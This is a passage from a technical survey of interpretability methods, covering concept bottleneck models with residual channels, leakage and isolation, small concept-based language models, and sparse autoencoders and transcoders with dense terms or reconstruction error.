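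The mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy from 72 to 67 per cent on a dataset of knee X-rays. On a version of CUB with noisy concept labels, it lowered accuracy from 76 to 73 per cent because it pushed the model towards concepts that were of little use. The penalty is also a problem in principle, because if texture is correlated with roundness, a channel that must be independent of roundness can't represent texture fully. The penalty then assigns the shared variation to roundness, much as restricted spatial regression assigns it to the covariates.

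### Measuring reliance on the channel

The Sidechannel Independence Score of Debot and Marra turns this kind of test into one number. They run a trained model on each input twice, once normally and once with the channel ablated. The score is the share of inputs on which both runs give the same answer:

SIS = share of inputs x for which answer(x) = answer(x with the channel off)

At 100 per cent, the channel never changes the answer, though it may change the model's confidence. With 1,000 test inputs, the bound they use puts the true score within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, at 95 per cent confidence. (Their own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow for that formula.)

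Debot and Marra use a similar quantity as a penalty during training, adding a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the channel. They tested this on several model designs and two datasets. In CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the concepts are facial attributes and do not fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, the concepts are enough to determine the answer.

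Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residual channels, even when the concepts contained all the information the task required. The penalty reduced this reliance more effectively than existing methods that encourage a model to use its concepts did.

In a linear model that predicts whether a face in CelebA is young, many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled channel units when there was no penalty. With the penalty, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. As in the worked regression example, the penalty determined which part received the large coefficients. Accuracy was 84.94 per cent without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it.

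A model may also need its channel because its predictor is too simple. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can compute this. But if one channel unit represents "the first and not the second" and another represents "the second and not the first", their sum gives the answer, even though the channel adds no information beyond the concepts. On MNIST-Addition, models with such limited predictors were accurate only when they depended entirely on the channel. Models that applied a neural network to the concepts could be accurate without depending on it.

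A low score can therefore mean that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the readable function is too restricted. Debot and Marra raise a related objection to independence penalties, which stop the channel from representing combinations of concepts and so lower accuracy in models that need those combinations. Their own penalty discourages every use of the channel, even to supply information that no concept covers.

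### The debate over leakage

These penalties are based on the assumption that the channel should carry as little information as possible. Researchers disagree about this, and the disagreement extends to models in which the extra information is hidden in the concept scores.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that leakage makes a model unsafe to supervise. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't include. During training, the model can learn to encode this information in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also alters the hidden information about spread, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

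They measure leakage as excess mutual information about the task:

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

Parisini and colleagues applied the same comparison to pairs of concepts, to detect when one concept's score carries information about another. In a toy task, the answer was yes if either of two concepts was true. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the task's answers than like the concept itself. Across models and datasets, they found that their leakage scores strongly predicted how well models performed after interventions. They identified several causes of leakage, including incomplete concept lists, weak supervision of the concepts, and a predictor of the wrong form.

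Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model ignore corrections, but denies that it has to. He proposes the term benign leakage for extra information that meets two conditions. It must supply what the concepts lack, and it must leave each concept's own information in a part of the model that a user can edit. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the task error after every concept score has its true value:

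L_int = average error of f(true concepts, channel)

He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts and a channel of 500 unlabelled units. The model with this loss was 73.3 per cent accurate, against 47.6 per cent for a model that had no channel and whose predictor learned from true concepts. The two models recognised concepts about equally well. The leaky model was also more accurate on average across tests in which he corrected anywhere from none to all of the concepts.

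He then compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the model without a channel had 4.31 of the five in common. Two models without a channel, trained from different random starting points, had 4.45 in common. When the leaky model was trained without the extra loss, it had only 2.01 in common with the model without a channel. The trends under intervention also held on four other datasets, though on one he randomly switched off 75 per cent of the channel's units during training to stop it memorising examples.

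Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the loss works because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using an available concept is simpler than encoding it again in the channel. Another possible reason, based on the regression algebra, is that the true labels contain variation that a channel computed from the image can't reproduce, so using them can make the predictor more accurate. This may be especially true on CUB, where every image of a species has the same concept labels. The labels therefore describe a bird's wing even if a branch hides it.

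This is strong evidence that a large channel and useful concepts can coexist, but weaker evidence of how much credit the concepts deserve. The weight comparison is between the largest individual weights, but 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, as the ten copies did in the worked example. The loss also trains the model to respond to true concepts, so a good response after training is weaker evidence of how the model uses its own predicted concepts when nobody intervenes. Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the loss to a network with no concept training, treating 22 ordinary neurons as concepts, and that network became responsive too.

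His argument is most convincing for a user who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them. Parisini and colleagues are concerned with a user who reads a concept score and assumes that it measures the concept it is labelled with. A separate channel partly addresses that concern, because the model no longer has to encode the missing information in the score for tumour grade.

### Letting a correction reach the channel

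Correcting a concept usually leaves the channel unchanged, even if both reflect the same mistake. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change this. For each image, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the channel, including how they vary together. If a user changes the concept scores from their predicted values ĉ to c, the model moves the channel's expected value from r̂ to

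r̂ + K(c − ĉ)

Here K holds the coefficients from a linear regression of the channel on the concepts, calculated from the predicted covariances.

The experiments tested the model on reduced concept lists for CUB and for AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animals. The table shows accuracy before any correction, except in the first row, which shows the accuracy of a linear classifier given the true concepts.

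| Model | CUB, 22 of 112 concepts | AwA2, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Same type of model without a channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| With a channel | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| With a channel and Espinosa Zarlenga's loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

Marcou and colleagues also varied the channel's size, which gave the result most relevant to the question of credit. With 20 units and no extra loss, accuracy on CUB rose as they corrected more concepts. With 500 units, accuracy hardly changed, although the model recognised the concepts about equally well. The model was predicting mainly from the larger channel, as the regression with many copies would suggest. With the extra loss, models with either channel size responded strongly to corrections.

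Updating the channel also changes what an intervention measures, because the measured effect can then include part of the channel's effect. In the earlier example, the score is round + texture, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. If texture is in the channel, raising roundness by 1 while texture stays fixed raises the score by 1. If the model also moves texture to the value predicted from the new roundness, the score rises by 1.9, which is the coefficient roundness gets when an analyst fits the features first. The published model converts the scores to zeros and ones before predicting, so this calculation is only a guide to its behavior.

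Marcou and colleagues note that corrections barely change the channel when the model predicts almost no covariance between a concept and the channel for any single image, because K is then close to zero. This can happen even when the two are correlated across images.

### Isolation and consistency

The designs above discourage the channel from taking over. Barbiero and colleagues propose a rule, called isolation, under which it can't affect what the interpretable part learns. They state it as a condition on training:

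switch off(train(model)) = train(switch off(model))

An engineer can train the full model and then remove the residual, or remove the residual first and train what remains. Isolation requires both routes to produce the same interpretable model after any number of training steps.

Ordinary joint training of F(c) + r(z) violates this condition, because r changes the error that F learns from. Barbiero and colleagues instead use two losses:

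- loss for F: L(F(c), y)
- loss for r: L(stop[F(c)] + r(z), y)

The stop operation passes on the value of F(c) but blocks its gradient. The residual therefore learns to correct F's predictions, but no training signal from the residual reaches F.

In the linear case, isolation is the features-first rule. Let F be Xb and r be Zg, with squared error. Under joint training, the gradient for b is proportional to

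Xᵀ(Xb + Zg − y)

and changes whenever g does. Under isolation it is proportional to

Xᵀ(Xb − y)

which does not contain the residual at all. Setting it to zero gives the coefficients of a plain regression of y on the features. The residual then fits y − Xb.

Isolation therefore removes the residual's influence on the coefficients but not confounding. In the example of roundness and texture, roundness again gets a coefficient of 1.9 when its true coefficient is 1. What remains for the residual is texture − 0.9 × round. If the residual reads both cues, it can learn this exactly, and the full model is correct:

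1.9 × round + (texture − 0.9 × round) = round + texture

But two experiments on this model now give different results. Raising the roundness score by hand adds 1.9 to the output. Making the fruit in the picture rounder, without changing its texture, adds only 1, because the residual also responds to the change and subtracts 0.9.

Consistency is a separate requirement about interventions. It holds if changing the concepts from c to c′ has the same effect on the full model f as on the interpretable model alone:

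f(c′, z) − f(c, z) = F(c′) − F(c)

If lowering "round" reduces the interpretable model's score by 0.5, it must also reduce the full model's score by 0.5. When the full model adds the residual to the interpretable model's score, this always holds if the residual depends only on the input z. The requirement restricts the model when the residual also depends on the concepts, because the residual could then cancel the effect of the user's change.

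### Four interpretable language models

Barbiero and colleagues tested these ideas by training small language models from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The models used a four-layer GPT-2 architecture and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. An automatic pipeline supplied 623 concepts. The interpretable models learned to predict the next token from the true concept labels through a linear layer.

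They compared an ordinary language model with four interpretable designs:

- a bottleneck model, which predicts from concepts alone
- a model with an unconstrained residual
- a model in the style of Steerling, a released concept-based language model, whose training objective encourages isolation and consistency
- a model with isolation built into its architecture and a loss that encourages consistency

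The bottleneck model, which used only concepts, had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the isolated design had the lowest perplexity of the four.

To measure the concepts' causal effect, the researchers changed concept activations and recorded the average change in the probabilities of the next token.

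| Design | Parameters | Causal effect of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, no residual | 4.9 million | reference |
| Unconstrained residual | 9.8 million | about one third of the reference |
| Isolated and consistent residual | 6.0 million | about twice the unconstrained model's |

The unconstrained model recognised concepts slightly better than the bottleneck model, but its concepts had lost about two thirds of their effect on the output. Checking only concept accuracy would not have revealed this loss. In the isolated design, the concepts had the same effect whether the residual was on or off.

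The Steerling-style model had the weakest causal effect, but its figure isn't comparable to the others because changing a concept in that design means adding a vector to the early layers, and the rest of the network then processes the change.

Barbiero and colleagues also checked whether concepts could steer the text. They switched groups of related concepts off and on and measured the total probability of the tokens associated with each group. Switching on a group more than doubled this probability in the bottleneck and isolated models and increased it less in the unconstrained one. In the Steerling-style model, suppressing a group brought the probability close to zero, and adding it brought the probability to about the bottleneck model's level. A design can therefore do poorly on average causal effect and still give a user good control over particular words.

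*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier design with a similar weakness. Without an adversarial module, which trains one part of a network against another, setting a concept neuron such as "sport" to a high value steered the text little better than chance.

Size confounds the comparison between the unconstrained and isolated models. The unconstrained model has 4.9 million more parameters than the bottleneck model, while the isolated one has only 1.1 million more. (These counts include some stored values that training doesn't change.) Larger residuals tend to take more credit, so part of the difference may come from size rather than isolation. A fairer test would give both designs a residual of the same size.

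The results also don't quite match the theory. If isolation held for the whole model, switching off the residual would leave the bottleneck model, and the concepts would have the same effect in both. In the reported figures, the concepts' effect in the isolated model is about two thirds of their effect in the bottleneck model. One possible reason is that the shared GPT-2 backbone was trained jointly with everything else. If the residual's training signal reached the backbone, it could have changed the concept scores even though it never reached the layer that takes them as input. The consistency loss or ordinary variation between training runs could also account for some of the gap.

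The experiment supports the claim that a model can gain accuracy from a residual without losing most of its concepts' effect. Barbiero and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. But turning off the isolated model's residual returned its perplexity to roughly that of the bottleneck model, so most of the improvement in prediction came from the residual, which nobody can interpret.

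### Models trained without isolation

Isolation is a property of a training run, so an analyst can't add it to a finished language model. Barbiero and colleagues classify probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders as lacking isolation, because the model under study entirely determines the features these methods extract. An analyst could freeze such a model, fit a concept predictor to its activations and then fit a residual, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do. This would isolate the concept predictor from the residual. But the predictor's coefficients would show how well the concepts predict the output when the variation they share with the residual is credited to them first, and the network might compute the output in another way.

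The loss of two thirds also cannot be generalized to other models, because it comes from one unconstrained residual, one set of concepts and one small architecture. In the bird experiments of Marcou and colleagues, enlarging the channel from 20 to 500 units was enough to produce a model that barely responded to corrections, whereas the smaller version had responded to them.

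## Experiments on sparse dictionaries trained with a dense term

The reconstruction error of an ordinary sparse autoencoder is a remainder, so it can't compete with the latents during training. Several research groups have deliberately added a term that can:

activation = sparse latents + dense term + error

The dense term is usually a linear map. It can be active on every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas most latents have to be off most of the time.

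Researchers add a dense term because sparse dictionaries seem to represent some parts of an activation badly. Despite the sparsity limit, dictionaries usually contain some dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, so each pair works like one number that can be positive or negative. Removing these latents' directions from the activations suppressed dense latents in newly trained dictionaries, so dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations. Some tracked a token's position in the text, and others its part of speech.

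A dense term could do this work instead of the latents. It could also absorb features that the latents would have represented well, and interventions on those latents would then underestimate the features' effects. This risk should grow with the flexibility of the term, which ranges in these studies from a single direction to a full matrix.

### A single direction

In the middle layers of many language models, a few entries of the activation are far larger than the rest. These massive activations help make certain tokens attract attention from later ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in ten models, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

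They prove that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild such a direction perfectly in infinitely many ways. Let the activation be a times v, where v is a direction of length 1 and a is positive. Choose any direction u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and give the dictionary two latents with the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have the value a / (2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. A second pair with reversed signs handles negative values of a. Every choice of θ and u gives another perfect dictionary. If two dictionaries use the same θ but perpendicular choices of u, the similarity between their latents is cos²θ, which approaches zero as θ approaches 90°. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't help to choose between these dictionaries if the limit is two or more.

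The cancellation also distorts ablation results. Removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of a² / (4 cos²θ). At 60 degrees this is a², the same as removing both. At 80 degrees it is 8.3a², about eight times the error from removing both. Each latent then looks extremely important, mainly because the other is still present when it is removed.

Trained dictionaries behave much like this. Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero and ranked the latents by how much this raised the model's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting the next token. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a dictionary trained from another random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average rise in cross-entropy.

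Their remedy, bypass, is a dense term with one direction. They subtract the PC1 component, train the dictionary on the remainder, and add the component back afterwards. The table shows how many of the 50 most important latents recurred in another training run.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Recurring latents, ordinary | Recurring latents, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 99.5% |
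| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87% | 93.5% |

The bypass also reduced the credit given to the latents, but most of the lost credit had belonged to latents whose importance came from cancelling one another. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 latents fell from 0.097 to 0.014 nats of cross-entropy. Delisle and Tan got nearly the same figure, 0.013, with the original dictionary by leaving latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking.

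Bypass also improved reconstruction of the activation outside PC1. An ordinary dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Bypass reduced that error by 34 per cent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to offset the extra PC1 coefficient, Qwen kept nearly all of the gain and three other models kept between 68 and 80 per cent of it. This is good evidence that the term frees dictionary capacity for the rest of the activation. The term does less to make the latents more meaningful. Probes on 20 latents had about the same average accuracy with and without bypass, and the share of all latents that recurred between runs stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

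Changing the penalty had a similar effect on the ranking. With a penalty on the size of the latents' values, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred across separate runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 per cent. This penalty should in theory favour a single latent along PC1, because partly aligned latents need larger values to rebuild the same component. But the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50. Separate runs can therefore agree closely without finding the simplest decomposition.

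### Twenty-four directions

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues give the dense term more capacity. They argue that activations contain a compact component that the model needs but no sparse dictionary can express well. To test this, they place a linear bottleneck beside the dictionary. The bottleneck compresses the activation to a few numbers, with no limit on how often each is active, and then expands them back to full size.

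One experiment used a bottleneck of 24 numbers on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents in the dictionary by up to 84 per cent. At the same sparsity, it also improved sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few latents, for both kinds of autoencoder tested. Both kinds also did better on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the latents for one concept changes the prediction of that concept but not of others.

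The number of dense latents would fall whether the bottleneck took only content unsuited to sparse latents or also took content from interpretable features, because the dictionary would have less dense content to represent in either case. The improved probing results are more informative because they suggest that the tested concepts became easier to find among the latents, which would be surprising if the bottleneck had taken them.

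Deng and colleagues then removed different components and measured the damage.

| Component removed | Next-token cross-entropy | MMLU topic classification |
|---|---|---|
| What the bottleneck absorbed | 7.5 times as high | from 98.7% to chance |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 times as high | – |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the absorbed part | 2.9 times as high | – |
| 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topic | – | almost unchanged |

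(MMLU is a set of exam questions from many school and university subjects, so the topic here is the subject of a question.)

The absorbed part is geometrically almost the same as the top principal components, yet removing it did far more damage than removing those components, possibly because a bottleneck can read from one set of directions and write to another. Subtracting its output then differs from erasing 24 directions, and may leave the model with an activation unlike any it normally produces.

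The 7.5-fold increase in cross-entropy shows that the model depends on the absorbed component, but its size also suggests that part of the damage comes from disrupting the network's normal operation. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats. If the intact model's cross-entropy was above 1.7 nats, as is usual for a model of this size on ordinary text, the increase made it worse than uniform guessing. A model that had only lost some information could still do better than that by favoring common words.

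### Why removing hundreds of latents had less effect

Deng and colleagues conclude from the other two ablations that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly. If removing 2,048 latents that track topic doesn't affect topic classification, either the remaining latents carry enough of the same information or the reconstruction error stayed in place and supplied it.

Ordinary latents can produce this kind of redundancy. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has on average about 1 per cent of its squared length inside any given 24-dimensional subspace. A latent with such a direction contributes little there, but the contributions of many can add up. Removing only the most aligned latents leaves all of these small contributions in place.

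The dense bottleneck changes the credit measured by ablation. In an ordinary dictionary, removing the topic latents would suggest that the model barely uses them to represent topic, even though the activation contains topic information. With the bottleneck, one ablation removes all the information the classifier can use. This shows the total effect in one place, but the bottleneck's 24 numbers have no labels.

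### Two readings of the topic result

Deng and colleagues favour the interpretation that the dense component is real and the bottleneck leaves the latents to do what they do well. Topic is a plausible example of something dense. A latent for chemistry would have to stay on throughout a passage about chemistry, which a sparsity limit discourages. The retraining experiments of Sun and colleagues also support this interpretation.

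The bottleneck may also have moved topic information out of the latents. Analysts hope to find labels like "chemistry" in a dictionary, and a safety team might want to monitor them. If the sparse part alone no longer reveals the topic, anyone who reads only the latents will miss it. How strongly the result supports this reading depends on how the topic classifier was trained. A classifier trained on the full activation may fail without the dense component simply because its inputs have changed. If a new classifier trained on the sparse part also scored at chance, that would indicate that the information had left the latents.

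Both readings can be right, since a property can be naturally dense and still be something people want to see. The instability in the previous experiments doesn't settle the question either. Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents of Gemma-2-2B were already largely reproducible one layer later, so the bottleneck's gains must come from more than repairing PC1.

### A full linear path in skip transcoders

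A skip transcoder has a much larger dense term. Beside the sparse latents of an ordinary transcoder, it has a full matrix from the MLP's input to its output:

predicted output = W_dec · latents + b + W_skip · input

The matrix helps because the transcoder's sparse latents can only change its output within 64 dimensions while the same 64 latents stay active. If the MLP also multiplies every direction of its input by 0.1, a single matrix can reproduce that scaling, but no set of 64 latents can.

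In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders of this kind for Google's Gemma 3 models. They expect the skip connection to carry existing features forward, for example by rotating them, so that the latents can mainly represent new or nonlinear structure. They found the skip connection beneficial and recommend it for tracing circuits.

Better reconstruction doesn't establish the expected division of labour, though the expectation is reasonable. The matrix can express any linear function of the input, whether it copies a feature or computes a new one. Suppose an MLP adds the direction for "France" in proportion to how strongly the direction for "Paris" is present in its input. The skip path can do this alone, in which case the transcoder needs no latent for the step from the city to the country. An analyst looking for such a latent would find none, even though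 the MLP performs the step.

Because the skip path is linear, an earlier latent's effect through it can still be calculated from the weights. If the latent writes the direction d, the skip path adds W_skip · d for each unit of d. A circuit graph that includes this calculation attributes the effect to the earlier "Paris" latent, while one that treats the skip path as a single unlabelled block omits the connection.

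McDougall and colleagues released each transcoder with and without the skip connection, and trained some from several random seeds. Anyone can check which latents disappear when the skip connection is added, and whether the same ones disappear in every run.

### An earlier layer fitted first

In *ReSAE*, the dense term comes from an earlier layer of the same network. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the observation that much of a layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers, so separate dictionaries learn the same content repeatedly. They fit a linear map with a constant, called an affine map, from one selected layer to the next. They then train the later dictionary only on what the map fails to predict:

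r = h_later − (A · h_earlier + c)

In regression terms, this fits the dense part first and then fits the features to what is left, the reverse of isolation in concept models. The table compares the resulting dictionaries with ordinary ones trained on the full activation.

| Test | Ordinary | Residualized |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia-1.4B | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Rise in cross-entropy when the dictionaries replace several layers in one pass, Gemma-2-9B | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
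| Probe accuracy with five latents, Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Removing a spurious cue, Pythia-1.4B with 160 active latents, ablating in every selected layer | −0.013 | −0.124 |

In Gemma, the residualized dictionaries reconstructed less of the activation than ordinary dictionaries but preserved the model's predictions better. The same was true in Pythia at every sparsity level when each dictionary received clean activations. When errors could pass from one replaced layer to the next, ordinary dictionaries did better at the lowest sparsity budgets, and residualized ones did better at 160 and 320 active latents.

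The comparison isn't quite equal because the reconstruction of a later layer includes the mapped reconstructions of all the earlier ones. By the fourth selected layer, it draws on four sets of active latents instead of one. The probe can also use latents from any selected layer, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the later dictionaries kept the concepts.

The last row is the clearest sign that residualized dictionaries have a drawback. The test removes latents tied to an irrelevant attribute and checks whether a classifier stops relying on that attribute while still performing its task well. The residualized dictionaries scored lower, which is worse on this test. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing these dictionaries' latents from several layers at once also removes useful information. They conclude that residualized dictionaries suit some uses better than others.

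The regression algebra also implies that credit can go to the wrong layer, because a map can predict features from an earlier layer that the network did not carry forward from it. If "Paris" at an early layer always leads the network to compute "France" at a later one, the regression predicts "France" from "Paris" and subtracts it. The later dictionary then does not need a latent for "France", even though the later layer computed it. As with the skip path, one can trace the effect to an earlier latent by applying A to its direction, but this still credits the earlier layer with the later layer's computation.

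*SCALAR* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps content carried over from earlier layers in sparse latents. Its Staircase autoencoders share the features of earlier layers with the dictionaries of later ones. Between 55 and 75 per cent of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers, and an analyst can examine each of them.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) predicts part of each activation from the preceding text instead of from an earlier layer. The method uses attention for this prediction and represents the rest of the activation with sparse latents orthogonal to the predicted part. In the models studied, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current token's activation. Activations also became more complex as a text went on, which conflicts with the usual assumption that a similar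 number of latents is enough at every position.

They then study the predictable part instead of setting it aside. This part divided stories into events and correctly parsed garden path sentences, which at first lead a reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. These results support the view that slow-moving information can have structure that sparse latents miss. But orthogonality doesn't determine which part should get credit. If the context establishes a topic and the current word mentions it again, the prediction can absorb the variation that the context and the word share.

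### Training the dense term with the dictionary

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a dense term to a dictionary for OpenLLaMA-3B, either by fitting the term after the dictionary was trained or by training both together. The term takes the dictionary's latents as input and has a linear part and a part that depends on products of latents. Fitting it afterwards reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, while joint training reduced the error by 41 per cent, from 0.275 to 0.162.

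These percentages have different baselines. The sequential version used only the 250 most active latents, while the joint model allowed 1,024, so joint training doesn't account for all of the difference.

Joint training also split the dictionary's latents into two groups by the length of their directions. Those with short directions contributed mainly through the dense term. Claflin interprets this as evidence that networks store the identity of features separately from how they combine.

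The published formula suggests caution about the linear part, which accounted for most of the improvement. If latent i has the value fᵢ, the dictionary's direction dᵢ and the dense term's weights wᵢ, and both paths receive the same latents, then

Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

One set of directions could therefore replace both. As in the regression with exact copies, the data can't determine how much of a latent's effect is direct. A short direction doesn't show that a latent is unimportant, and the two groups may result from training. The nonlinear part can't be merged this way. Intervening on one of its features changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both properties together.

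### Telling theft from division of labour

Three measurements would help to decide whether a dense term takes credit from the latents or does separate work.

| Measurement | Expected if it takes credit | Expected if it does separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating a latent, compared with its match in a dictionary trained without the term | Falls | Changes little |
| Effects of latents as the rank of the term increases | Keep falling | Level off at some rank |
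| Concepts that a probe can read from the term | Include some that latents expressed well before and no longer do | Are mainly ones that latents expressed badly |

A comparison of effects with and without the dense term has to match individual latents. In GPT-2, comparing the 50 largest effects would have made it look as if PC1 bypass took credit from interpretable latents, when most of the reduction in effects came from latents that cancelled one another. The comparison also needs several training runs, because many latents have no match even between two ordinary dictionaries.

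For the rank test, an engineer could train bottlenecks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, to well beyond 24 dimensions, keeping the number of active latents fixed. If the dense component is compact, the gains should level off once the bottleneck can hold it. In the earlier regression example, by contrast, the feature's coefficient kept falling as the residual gained copies. A bottleneck with random directions can control for the extra capacity. Delisle and Tan used this control in a vision model. Bypassing PC1 reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 34.3 to 33.3 per cent, while bypassing a random direction gave 34.4 per cent.

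To test whether the dense term has taken over information that the latents would otherwise represent, the analyst would train new probes on the dense term, on the latents beside it, and on the latents of an ordinary dictionary. The ordinary dictionary is needed because its latents may also represent topic poorly, in which case finding topic in the dense term's 24 numbers would not show that the information had moved. If a few latents predicted "chemistry" well in the ordinary dictionary but not in the new one, while the dense term predicted it well, the information has moved from the latents to the dense term. The probes on the dense term would then provide directions for labelling it, and an experimenter could patch along those directions to check whether the model uses them.

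## Measurements of the error left by sparse dictionaries in language models

Without a dense term beside the dictionary, the reconstruction error is again a remainder, so it can't compete with the latents during training and gets credit only for what the dictionary fails to encode.

Sparse dictionaries can leave a substantial share of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. The share can be larger in bigger models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to all later layers, left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs of Qwen3-8B-Base unexplained, averaged over the layers. In a version with the same number of active latents in every layer, the unexplained share exceeded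 40 per cent in some middle layers but was below 4 per cent in the last one.

Measuring an error by variance can make it look smaller than measuring it by length. An error with 15 per cent of an activation's squared length has 39 per cent of the activation's length. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) subtracts this ratio of lengths from 1, which would give 61 per cent here, and treats the result as a limit on what an analysis of latents can establish, because changing the latents leaves the error unchanged.

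Neither figure measures credit, because a large error may lie in directions that later layers ignore and a small one may contain the information that determines the answer. A small error is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found features the model learned in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often reconstruct the activations of randomly initialised networks about as well as those of trained ones.

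### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues tested how much of a sparse autoencoder's error a linear regression could predict from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested on the rest. Depending on the autoencoder, the regression explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, and typically about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained.

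Missing features would make part of the error linearly predictable from the activation. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A linear map can recover the strength from the activation, and so predict this part of the error, as long as other features don't overlap too much with the missing one.

Shrinkage could also make an error predictable. If every reconstruction were the activation times 0.9, the error would be the activation times 0.1. The reconstructions in Gemma were about 10 per cent too short, but shrinkage does not fully explain why the error was predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, whereas Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

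They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error:

error = Bx + nonlinear error

The linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider with about the same number of active latents. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, though it fell somewhat in others. The new latents therefore seem to capture mostly what was previously linear error. If the trend holds, widening the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error in the middle layers.

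Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent. The latents of the first also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, and the nonlinear error has some structure, since an autoencoder could explain 41 per cent of its variance.

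When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Both parts affect the predictions, so an analyst can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise just because it is hard to describe.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search that chose the latents for each activation. This cut the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network helped slightly more, predicting up to about 10 per cent of the total error.

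### Why a dictionary can omit what it could express

A feature can be left in the error even if the dictionary has the right directions for it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised dictionary that could reconstruct every activation perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty. The penalty biases the dictionary towards content that needs only a few latents.

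Suppose an activation contains a verbal cue, such as the word "therefore", with a strength of 3 along one direction. It also contains a reasoning process spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with a strength of 0.3 along each. Both parts have a length of 3. The autoencoder chooses its latents to minimise

half the squared error + 0.5 × sum of the latents

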